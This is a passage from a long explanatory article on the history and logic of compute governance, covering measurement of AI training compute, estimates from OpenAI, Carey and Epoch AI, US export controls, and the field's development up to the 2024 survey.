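# The development of compute governance as a field of AI policy research

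## What compute governance is and the argument it rests on

Compute governance is the study and practice of using control over computing hardware to observe, steer or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means both the computing power used to train or run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. A government practises compute governance when it refuses a licence to export AI chips to China, makes companies report their largest training runs, or pays for supercomputer time for university researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by nineteen researchers from academia, civil society and industry, pointed out that governments were already doing all of these things and aimed to supply a general theory of them.

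Interest in hardware comes from comparing it with the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. Skilled people are hard to count and have rights that limit what a state may do with them. A chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship and plug in, and while one user is using its capacity, nobody else can.

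### Training, inference and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training. They run data through the network, compare its output with the desired output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as when a chatbot generates a reply.

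One training run takes far more compute than one reply, but a popular model produces billions of replies, so inference can take the larger share across the industry. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud division. Those figures come from the companies and predate the chatbot boom. People in the field still concentrate on training, mainly because running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. A regulator who misses the training run will therefore have great trouble finding the copies afterwards, especially if the developer has published the weights or a thief has taken them.

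The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. A total in FLOP measures how much computation was done, while FLOP per second measures how fast. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both. It required companies to report the training of any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is a total. It also required them to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is a speed. A cluster at exactly that speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so in practice it would take longer. (The order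 counted "operations" of any kind, since developers can do some of the arithmetic with whole numbers.)

### Why training happens in large data centres

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision common in training. Running at full speed, one H100 would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 20,000 of them would take about two months.

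Developers divide a training run among thousands of chips. Each round of adjustments to the weights depends on results from all the chips, so they exchange data continually over very fast connections. Because distance slows this exchange, developers put the chips close together, usually in one data centre with enough power and cooling for such densely packed hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimated the electricity demand of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced. Using Nvidia's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, they calculated that the cluster would need more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling, storage and network equipment.

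### How a chip reaches its user

A designer, most often Nvidia, plans the circuits of an AI chip but owns no factory to make them. It sends the plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using lithography machines that project patterns of light. A packaging company, or sometimes the foundry itself, then joins the processor to fast memory chips in a single unit and tests it. Manufacturers build these units into servers. Cloud providers buy the servers in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out access to them over a network.

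Most AI developers rent chips in this way, so the firm that trains a model usually doesn't own the chips it uses. Several of these steps are each carried out by only a few firms, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines.

A government can impose a legal requirement at each handover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, does this well before the point of sale. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes rules that require foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips fall under export control when BIS has not approved the designer.

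### The six premises

Researchers put the case for compute governance together piece by piece between 2018 and 2024. In plain words it runs as follows.

1. More training compute yields more capable models.
2. People can measure how much compute a training run used.
3. Outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, and can find out what the owners use them for.
4. Governments can deny people access to chips, because few firms make them.
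5. Governments can therefore use chips to see, allocate and restrict AI development.
6. Premises 1 to 4 will stay true long enough to matter.

Not every policy needs all six. A law that makes developers report large training runs requires a way to measure compute and to catch developers who don't report, but it would work even if anyone could buy chips. An export ban can work without anyone measuring training runs, as long as the government can deny access to chips. Neither policy is useful if compute has little effect on what a model can do.

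The evidence for that connection comes mainly from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that error on the training task, such as predicting the next word of a text, falls smoothly as compute grows. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. Legislators care about what models can do rather than next-word error, so the premise holds for policy purposes if models trained with more compute can generally do more, including more dangerous things.

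The premise that the most capable models need the most training compute already has exceptions. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 survey with some added commentary, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. Its training took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. A few specialised exceptions don't refute the premise for general-purpose models. It would fail if small training runs regularly produced models as capable as the largest ones, or if developers could make up for a small training run by using more compute at inference.

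Measurement looks like the safest of the six premises. Chips have published speeds, people can count them, and data centres record how many hours they run. The premise holds if two competent people with the same records reach nearly the same total, and if a developer cannot use bookkeeping to get under a legal threshold. The second condition is harder to meet, because someone has to decide whether the total includes later fine-tuning, or the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs served as training data. Sastry and colleagues conceded that methods for quantifying training compute were not yet fully standardised. If developers can choose whichever method suits them, the premise fails even if they count accurately.

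Large data centres can be detected because they cover the area of several football fields, need planning permission and grid connections, and show up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres of more than roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for a modest agency to track. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, though they had seen no demonstration of this for an AI supercomputer.

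An outsider who finds a data centre learns little about the work going on inside it, since most data centres also host ordinary computing. Operators can see some useful signs without reading their customers' data. For instance, a cluster that serves a chatbot needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster training a model mostly reads data from its own storage. But operators may not want to share this information. Large training runs are fully detectable only if an outsider can tell them from other work without taking the operator's word for it. Detection would fail altogether if developers learned to spread a training run efficiently over many small, scattered sites.

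For denial, the premise holds only if the refused buyer ends up with much less compute, which a refused licence does not prove. Smuggling, a rival chip industry or renting can all defeat denial, and renting did so in the 2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but could, as the rules then appeared to stand, rent time on the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly in lists of the top ten importers of AI chips. The controls on the chips themselves had worked, at least on paper, but the compute still reached the buyers they were meant to exclude. In November 2026 BIS (2026) responded with a rule against this kind of remote access.

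Premise 5 is a claim about what these facts about hardware allow governments to do, which Sastry and colleagues divide into three capacities. Visibility is knowing who develops and uses advanced AI. Allocation is changing who has compute and what it is used for, as when a state gives academics access to a public supercomputer. Enforcement is responding to broken rules, for example by cutting off a developer's supply of compute. The premise holds when a government learns something in time to act on it, or when a rule changes what developers build. Before Executive Order 14110, US officials typically heard of a new frontier model when the public did, so advance notice would count as a gain in visibility, while a register of chips that no official consults would not.

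The step from restricting compute to achieving a policy's goal often involves wishful thinking. Hardware-level controls are the clearest case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the main policies that rely on hardware or compute and identifies what each one assumes about technical feasibility without demonstrating it. BIS also states flatly, in a passage on its November 2026 rule quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. That will be true only if those companies need that much compute and cannot find enough of it elsewhere.

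The premise is also only about what governments are able to do. Heim and colleagues say that the same tools could be used to invade privacy or entrench an authoritarian regime, and that some things are better left ungoverned. They add that readers have reason to be suspicious of the paper because several co-authors are from OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate its field.

The whole argument weakens over time. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, and chips keep getting cheaper for the same speed. If, for illustration, the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>23</sup> in ten years, a thousandth as much, and far more people could afford it without attracting notice.

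Heim and colleagues reply that much depends on whether one worries about absolute or relative capability. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the developers with the most chips will also use the better algorithms, and the most capable models will still come from a handful of firms that a government can watch. This is a fair answer to concerns about the frontier, but not to concerns about a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, because other developers will reach that level later. Premise 6 therefore holds if the controls last long enough for governments to prepare for that wider spread, and fails if the ability becomes cheap to develop before they are ready. It also fails if states that lose access to foreign chips succeed in building their own supply chain, which they have a strong reason to attempt.

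### Timeline, 2018 to November 2026

- **2018:** Tim Hwang publishes an early paper on computing power and AI policy, and OpenAI publishes an analysis of growth in training compute.
- **April 2020:** Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors propose ways to check AI developers' claims.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS revises the 2022 controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
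- **30 October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110; President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- **14 February 2024:** Sastry and colleagues publish their survey of compute governance.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for general-purpose models.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, then announces in May that it will not enforce it.
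- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier models with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS opens exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China to case-by-case review.
- **19 November 2026:** The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.

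## Measuring how much compute AI training uses

Much of the early evidence for compute governance came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They pointed out that progress in algorithms and data is hard to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". They counted the operations used to train each model because they expected this to indicate how powerful the best models were better than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre would.

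### Counting operations and counting chip time

Amodei and Hernandez reconstructed the compute totals from research papers, using one of two methods, or both where they could. Both methods work for AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom.

One method counts the arithmetic. AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. Each image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, and each step is two operations. Training also includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total triples:

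1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations

OpenAI gave its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a theoretical speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the chips actually ran at a third of that speed:

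2 × 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two results differ by about 7%. OpenAI published both calculations for four other systems, and the largest gap among them was about 40%. Some figures were much rougher. For a neural translation system, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied their result by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, to allow for a production version trained on far more data. They aimed for their estimates to be correct within a factor of two or three.

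An error of that size hardly affects the main finding, that compute in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program published in October 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips, it would have grown sevenfold. Better chips therefore account for only a small part of the increase. Most of it happened because developers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 large experiments used up to a hundred.

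In November 2019 Girish Sastry, who later led the 2024 survey of compute governance, and three colleagues at OpenAI extended the series back to 1959. They found that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012, although their figures for the older systems were accurate only to within a factor of ten. They concluded from the data that governments should consider more funding for academic AI research, since some kinds of it were becoming expensive.

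### Whether anyone could afford the trend

Two months after OpenAI's original analysis, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable. Compute in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a fixed amount of compute fell tenfold only every four to twelve years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore had to rise five- to eightfold a year.

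Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He assumed that no company could spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. Companies would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, comparable to its peak spending on the Manhattan Project, and would reach its limit in five to six years. A thousandfold gain from specialised chips would add three or four years. He therefore put the outer limit at ten years, unless AI itself transformed the economy.

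OpenAI had already conceded that cost would eventually limit growth, but Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told a House committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware technology. By Carey's estimate, private companies could not sustain the trend for that long.

Carey was right that the trend would end, though spending never got close to his ceilings. He had called his dates upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop earlier for other reasons. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, well below the rate that the 3.4-month trend required. They calculated that, if this growth continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, about a twentieth of what Carey thought a company could pay.

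Carey also compared the trend with the human brain. Using the median of several estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain, he calculated that simulating eighteen years of childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. If the OpenAI trend continued, an AI experiment would use that much within 3.5 years. The comparison is very loose, since the estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude and the lowest was already below the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. But it shows why people worried about advanced AI cared about the exact growth rate.

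### A larger sample and a slower trend

OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15 systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. They chose models from 2020 onwards subjectively, because these had had little time to gather citations. Where a paper didn't give the total training compute, they estimated it with OpenAI's two methods. They counted only the final training run, because papers often leave out the trial runs before it.

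They divided the history into three eras:

- **Before deep learning, up to about 2010:** compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to Moore's law.
- **Deep learning, from about 2010:** it doubled roughly every six months.
- **Large scale, from late 2015:** companies began to build a separate group of models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend predicted. Compute in this group doubled about every ten months, while ordinary models continued at the earlier pace.

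Sevilla and colleagues first picked the members of the large-scale group by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and other models, although moving the cut-off changed the doubling times only slightly.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found that training compute for all models since AlexNet had doubled every 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. At that rate, compute grew about fourfold a year instead of more than tenfold. Other researchers had already used the faster figure. Lohn and Musser, for example, used it in early 2022 to project training costs and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

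To find out why the results differed, Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to late 2017. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. For models published between then and February 2022, they got 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than for either part because the trend line drops between the two. The line through the earlier models ends at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the line through the later ones starts at about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, some twenty times lower. A few enormous systems had made OpenAI's line steep, and the typical model that came after them was much smaller.

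Sevilla and colleagues thought OpenAI had mixed two trends together, though the data could also be read as a single trend that slowed after 2017. The compute used to train ordinary models grew at about the same rate throughout, doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues also cited Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. The two-trend explanation fits large-scale models less well, because their doubling time rose from 3.0 months to 8.7. But the 3.0-month figure is based on only seven models, so it could easily be wrong.

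They suggested possible causes for the slowdown among large models, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of engineering such large training runs, and limited budgets. They also said that companies might be training large models without publishing anything about them, in which case some of the slowdown would be an artefact of the data.

### Epoch AI and the current growth estimate

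The dataset behind the 2022 paper became the main public record of training compute. It is maintained by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that Sevilla co-founded and that says it began in 2021, while this work was under way. The dataset has since grown to more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI's staff use the published compute figure where there is one, and otherwise estimate it from the model's design and training data or from the hardware and training time. They label an estimate "confident" if they think it is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30.

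In an update with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI dropped the old definition of large-scale models and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Compute for these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch's researchers tentatively suggested that developers could scale up quickly in the early 2010s because experiments were small compared with existing hardware, but that beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> operations they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

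The researchers checked the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train in 2020. Growth of four to five times a year predicts a largest model of 1 to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The researchers knew the answer when they chose the rate, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. They acknowledged that with only the data available before GPT-3, they would have used rates between about three and seven times a year. Those rates give 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ninefold range. A forecaster in 2020 would still have got the order of magnitude roughly right.

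Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is a factor of four to six.

Hardware records provide a partial check on Epoch's estimates, since nobody can do more computation than their chips allow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the largest training runs with the largest industrial clusters, assuming that chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. Developers therefore had enough hardware for runs of the size Epoch estimated, and for larger ones.

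Estimates of training costs are consistent with this growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If compute per run grows fivefold a year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold, which is close to Epoch's separate estimate of 3.5-fold growth in training costs. This is faster than the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, so Carey's objection may become relevant again. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from there, they would reach $20 billion in mid-2028, although the largest companies can now afford more than they could when Carey chose that figure.

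Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Its researchers argue that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and they expect frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. After that, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

### How the 2018 trend held up

Training compute has grown much more slowly than OpenAI's original trend. AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, used 300,000 times AlexNet's 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Grok 4 came out 93 months later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 27 times by then, and the largest run would have taken about 2.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations. Epoch's largest published estimate, for Grok 4, is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 1/50,000 of that. At Grok 4's cost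 per operation, the extrapolated run would have cost $25 trillion, more than the US economy produced in the year Carey was writing.

The actual increase from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 was about 3,300-fold, which implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. That figure is misleading in the other direction, because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. Most of its training compute went into simulating games of Go to generate data, which was unusual for a machine-learning system. Epoch AI leaves it and its predecessor AlphaGo Master out of the main analysis of frontier growth, since the two of them make growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. The choice of starting point makes a large difference:

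| From | To | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000-fold | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3,300-fold | 7.9 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1,700-fold | 5.8 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1 billion-fold | 5.2 months |

A line through two points is a crude way to measure a trend, but the last row matches Epoch's current estimate. OpenAI was right that compute was growing far faster than Moore's law, but it overestimated the rate because its series ended on an exceptionally large system.

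Grok 4's training took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days of compute, just short of the amount Carey calculated for simulating a human childhood. At the growth rate OpenAI reported, training runs would have reached that level by early 2022.

### Less disclosure, weaker estimates

OpenAI's methods depend on developers publishing either a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, or which chips they used and for how long. Leading companies increasingly stopped publishing these details. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone would train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations before June 2027, noted that the exact figure for most frontier models is often proprietary. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, someone passed that mark around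 the end of 2025, but no public figure seems to confirm this or rule it out.

For models without published details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute from the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, whose estimate was 4.6 times too high.

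More fundamentally, this method assumes that more training compute yields more capable models, so compute governance researchers can't use its estimates to test that premise. The estimates also become less reliable as algorithmic efficiency improves. Epoch's researchers did not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute at inference to work through a problem before answering. Outsiders also can't assume that each new version is much bigger than the last, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke the earlier pattern of roughly hundredfold increases.

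The resulting uncertainty matters more for individual models than for the overall trend. A threefold error barely changes a trend spanning nine orders of magnitude, but it can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. In a list compiled around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, but it could give no compute figure for eight of them. It also listed 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might not be. The gaps are larger further from the frontier, and Epoch AI warns that the true number of models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations could easily be four times higher than its projections.

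Even the estimate that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the training used 246 million hours on H100 chips, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It describes xAI's public statements as often vague. To perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time, the chips would have to run at about 56% of their theoretical speed at ordinary training precision. That is possible, particularly if xAI did some of the work at lower precision, where the chips are faster. But at the one-third utilisation that OpenAI assumed in 2018, they would perform only about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the same time.

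In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, more than a year after the model's release. At a growth rate of five times a year, the largest run of November 2026 would use around 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but no public estimates appear to exist for that year's leading closed models. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to mid-2025 and closer to an extrapolation after that.

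Developers can still count the operations in their own training runs, so laws that require them to report the total remain workable. But outsiders have lost much of their ability to check that total. In 2020, Miles Brundage and his co-authors asked for a standard way to account for compute, which the field still lacked in 2024.

Final training runs are also a small part of what developers do with their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the total compute available to five leading developers for research, training and inference. Outsiders can estimate such totals from chip sales and data centres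 even when a company publishes nothing about its models. But the totals don't show how much compute went into any one model, which is what most legal thresholds are based on.

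## From scattered papers to a research programme, 2018–2024

In March 2018, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He was among the first to ask whether governments could use hardware to influence AI progress. OpenAI's analysis, published two months later, measured training compute to forecast that progress.

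Hwang complained that most accounts of AI's effects on society mentioned faster chips as a cause of recent breakthroughs but didn't discuss them further. A 2016 White House report, for example, listed powerful computers alongside big data and better algorithms as the three causes. Hwang thought the type of hardware mattered as well as the amount, because the type affects where AI systems can run, who controls them and which companies profit.

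Hwang argued that compute can substitute for data. A company with no historical records from farm machinery could still train agricultural robots if it had enough compute to simulate a farm. He expected this to help companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had plenty of compute, enter industries where they had no data.

Hwang discussed governance only in his conclusion. He wrote that hardware production is more centralised, easier to monitor and harder to shield from governance than software or data. He expected governments to use export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chipmakers and technical standards. At the time, most work on AI governance consisted of ethical principles for companies and researchers. Hwang thought these principles would become harder to enforce as more people gained the ability to use AI, so governing hardware would be a useful addition to them.

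He also warned that this advantage might not last. Researchers were working on one-shot learning, which lets a model learn from very few examples, and transfer learning, which lets it apply knowledge from one field to another. Either might reduce the need for compute, and worries about access to chips might speed up the research.

Both abilities arrived, but in models that needed more compute to train. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and it was the most compute-intensive model of 2020. Hwang's worry applies better to what people can do with a model after someone else has paid to train it. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

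### GovAI's research questions

The next step was *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. It collected projects for others to take up, on subjects as varied as nuclear strategists and fears about nanotechnology. Markus Anderljung wrote the part on compute.

He called compute a very promising "node" for AI governance, meaning a point at which to intervene. Powerful AI would probably need huge amounts of it, especially if models kept improving as they grew. It also seemed easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, because it takes up space, uses energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. He cited published work on chip supply from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and two forthcoming pieces, one by Miles Brundage,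 lead author of the April 2020 report on verifying developers' claims, and one by Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher. Much of the argument therefore circulated among a few people before outsiders could read it.

Anderljung asked whether governments should set up "compute funds" to give academics access to large computers. Supporters said that universities could no longer afford cutting-edge research and that society needed academics to scrutinise companies' work. He asked why governments shouldn't just give researchers money. Buying compute in bulk might be cheaper, and universities or funders might obstruct researchers who wanted to buy it themselves. But academics want citations, and hiring another researcher might produce more of them than a large training run would. If so, academics wouldn't become competitive with companies even if they had the chips.

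He also asked what cloud providers and chip companies should do about the computation their products make possible. Avin had suggested a sliding scale, on which actors with more compute would face more checks. The largest users would have to report what they were doing, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would carry out spot checks. Cloud providers can see more of what their customers do, but the users with the most compute often own their hardware, and there are fewer hardware companies to regulate.

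Anderljung expected strict rules in one place to drive customers elsewhere. His example was Parler, a social network that Amazon's cloud division dropped in early 2021 after people had used it to organise the storming of the US Capitol. Parler was back online with another provider within about a month. This is fairly weak evidence about AI developers, because a social network can run on ordinary servers, while a developer who loses access to thousands of connected AI chips has far fewer providers to turn to.

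The most prescient passage concerns China. CSET's researchers had argued that the United States and its allies should preserve China's dependence on imported chips and use it to restrict certain buyers. Anderljung thought they should use it sparingly, because he saw most of its value in keeping the two countries dependent on each other and letting the United States monitor where advanced chips went. He guessed that American policymakers would find it very hard not to overuse the tool, and that overuse would force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry. But he noted that the United States had allowed some supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which gave him a reason to doubt his guess.

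Sixteen months later the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. It is harder to say whether this caused China's push for self-sufficiency. Sastry and colleagues report that Chinese progress in chipmaking, including a fairly advanced chip for Huawei phones, increased fears that the controls were speeding up that push. They also cite the counterargument that China had been working towards self-sufficiency long before 2022.

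### A subfield with its own staff

*Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim, 2021) treated compute governance as a subfield of AI governance. It was the third part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series Lennart Heim published on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021. Heim was an electrical engineer who had worked on running machine learning on devices with limited resources. He wrote the series in a Stanford programme on existential risk, with one mentor from CSET and another from a hardware company, partly to find out whether the subject suited him. He spent about 300 hours on it and described his confidence as between "exploratory" and "my best guess".

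Heim, crediting Anderljung and Carlier, listed three features that make compute governable: it needs physical space, it needs energy and cooling water, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. He added that a few cloud companies control much of the world's compute, and that users could rent but not buy some of the best hardware, such as Google's TPU chips. The first two features both help outsiders detect a data centre, so the list contains two properties, detectability and supply chain concentration. In his conclusion, Heim mentioned another, that compute is easier to quantify than data or algorithms.

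He also claimed that people in AI governance agreed more about compute than about other topics. He said they wanted to restrict less cautious developers' access to it, although they hadn't agreed on a policy. He based this on his initial research and on conversations with people in the field, so it may describe only a small circle. Still, it shows how the purpose of compute governance had narrowed since 2018, when Hwang wrote about privacy, jobs and market power as well as international conflict.

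Heim thought it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export rules for AI hardware, and that they might legally classify it as a weapon within the next few decades. The US tightened its export rules in October 2022, a week short of a year later.

*Transformative AI and Compute* also noted that developers rarely published how much compute they had used or how much they had spent, which made forecasting hard. Heim shared the dataset he had helped to build, and a few months later he was a lead researcher on the study of 123 AI systems that corrected OpenAI's estimate of how fast compute was growing. In this period, the same few people often both measured compute and proposed ways to govern it.

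Institutions then took up compute governance. In August 2022, GovAI responded to the UK government's Future of Compute Review, an inquiry into the country's computing needs. By 2024 Heim was a research fellow at GovAI and led its compute governance work, according to his Lawfare biography. Other think tanks took up the subject after the US export controls gave it practical importance. In 2023, for instance, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published studies of chip smuggling. Heim later moved to RAND, a large American research organisation. He already regarded compute as a temporary lever for governing AI in a June 2023 podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

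### The 2024 survey

In February 2024 Sastry and eighteen co-authors brought these ideas together in a survey. The co-authors included Anderljung, Avin, Brundage and Heim, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the economist Diane Coyle. Five of the nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and four listed GovAI. Not every author endorsed every claim, and they disagreed considerably about which of the policies, if any, would be desirable.

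"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on four properties: outsiders can detect compute, owners can deny others its use, it can be quantified, and few firms supply it. The paper rates compute, data, algorithms, talent and trained models as high, medium or low on each property, and only compute rates high on all four. The one other high rating is for trained models, on concentration of supply. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they made the comparison more explicit than it had been.

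The earlier lists had covered some of the same ground:

| Property | Hwang, March 2018 | Anderljung and Carlier, June 2021 | Heim, October 2021 | Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Easier to monitor than software and data | Yes, because of its energy use and size | Yes, as two features: space, and energy and water | Yes |
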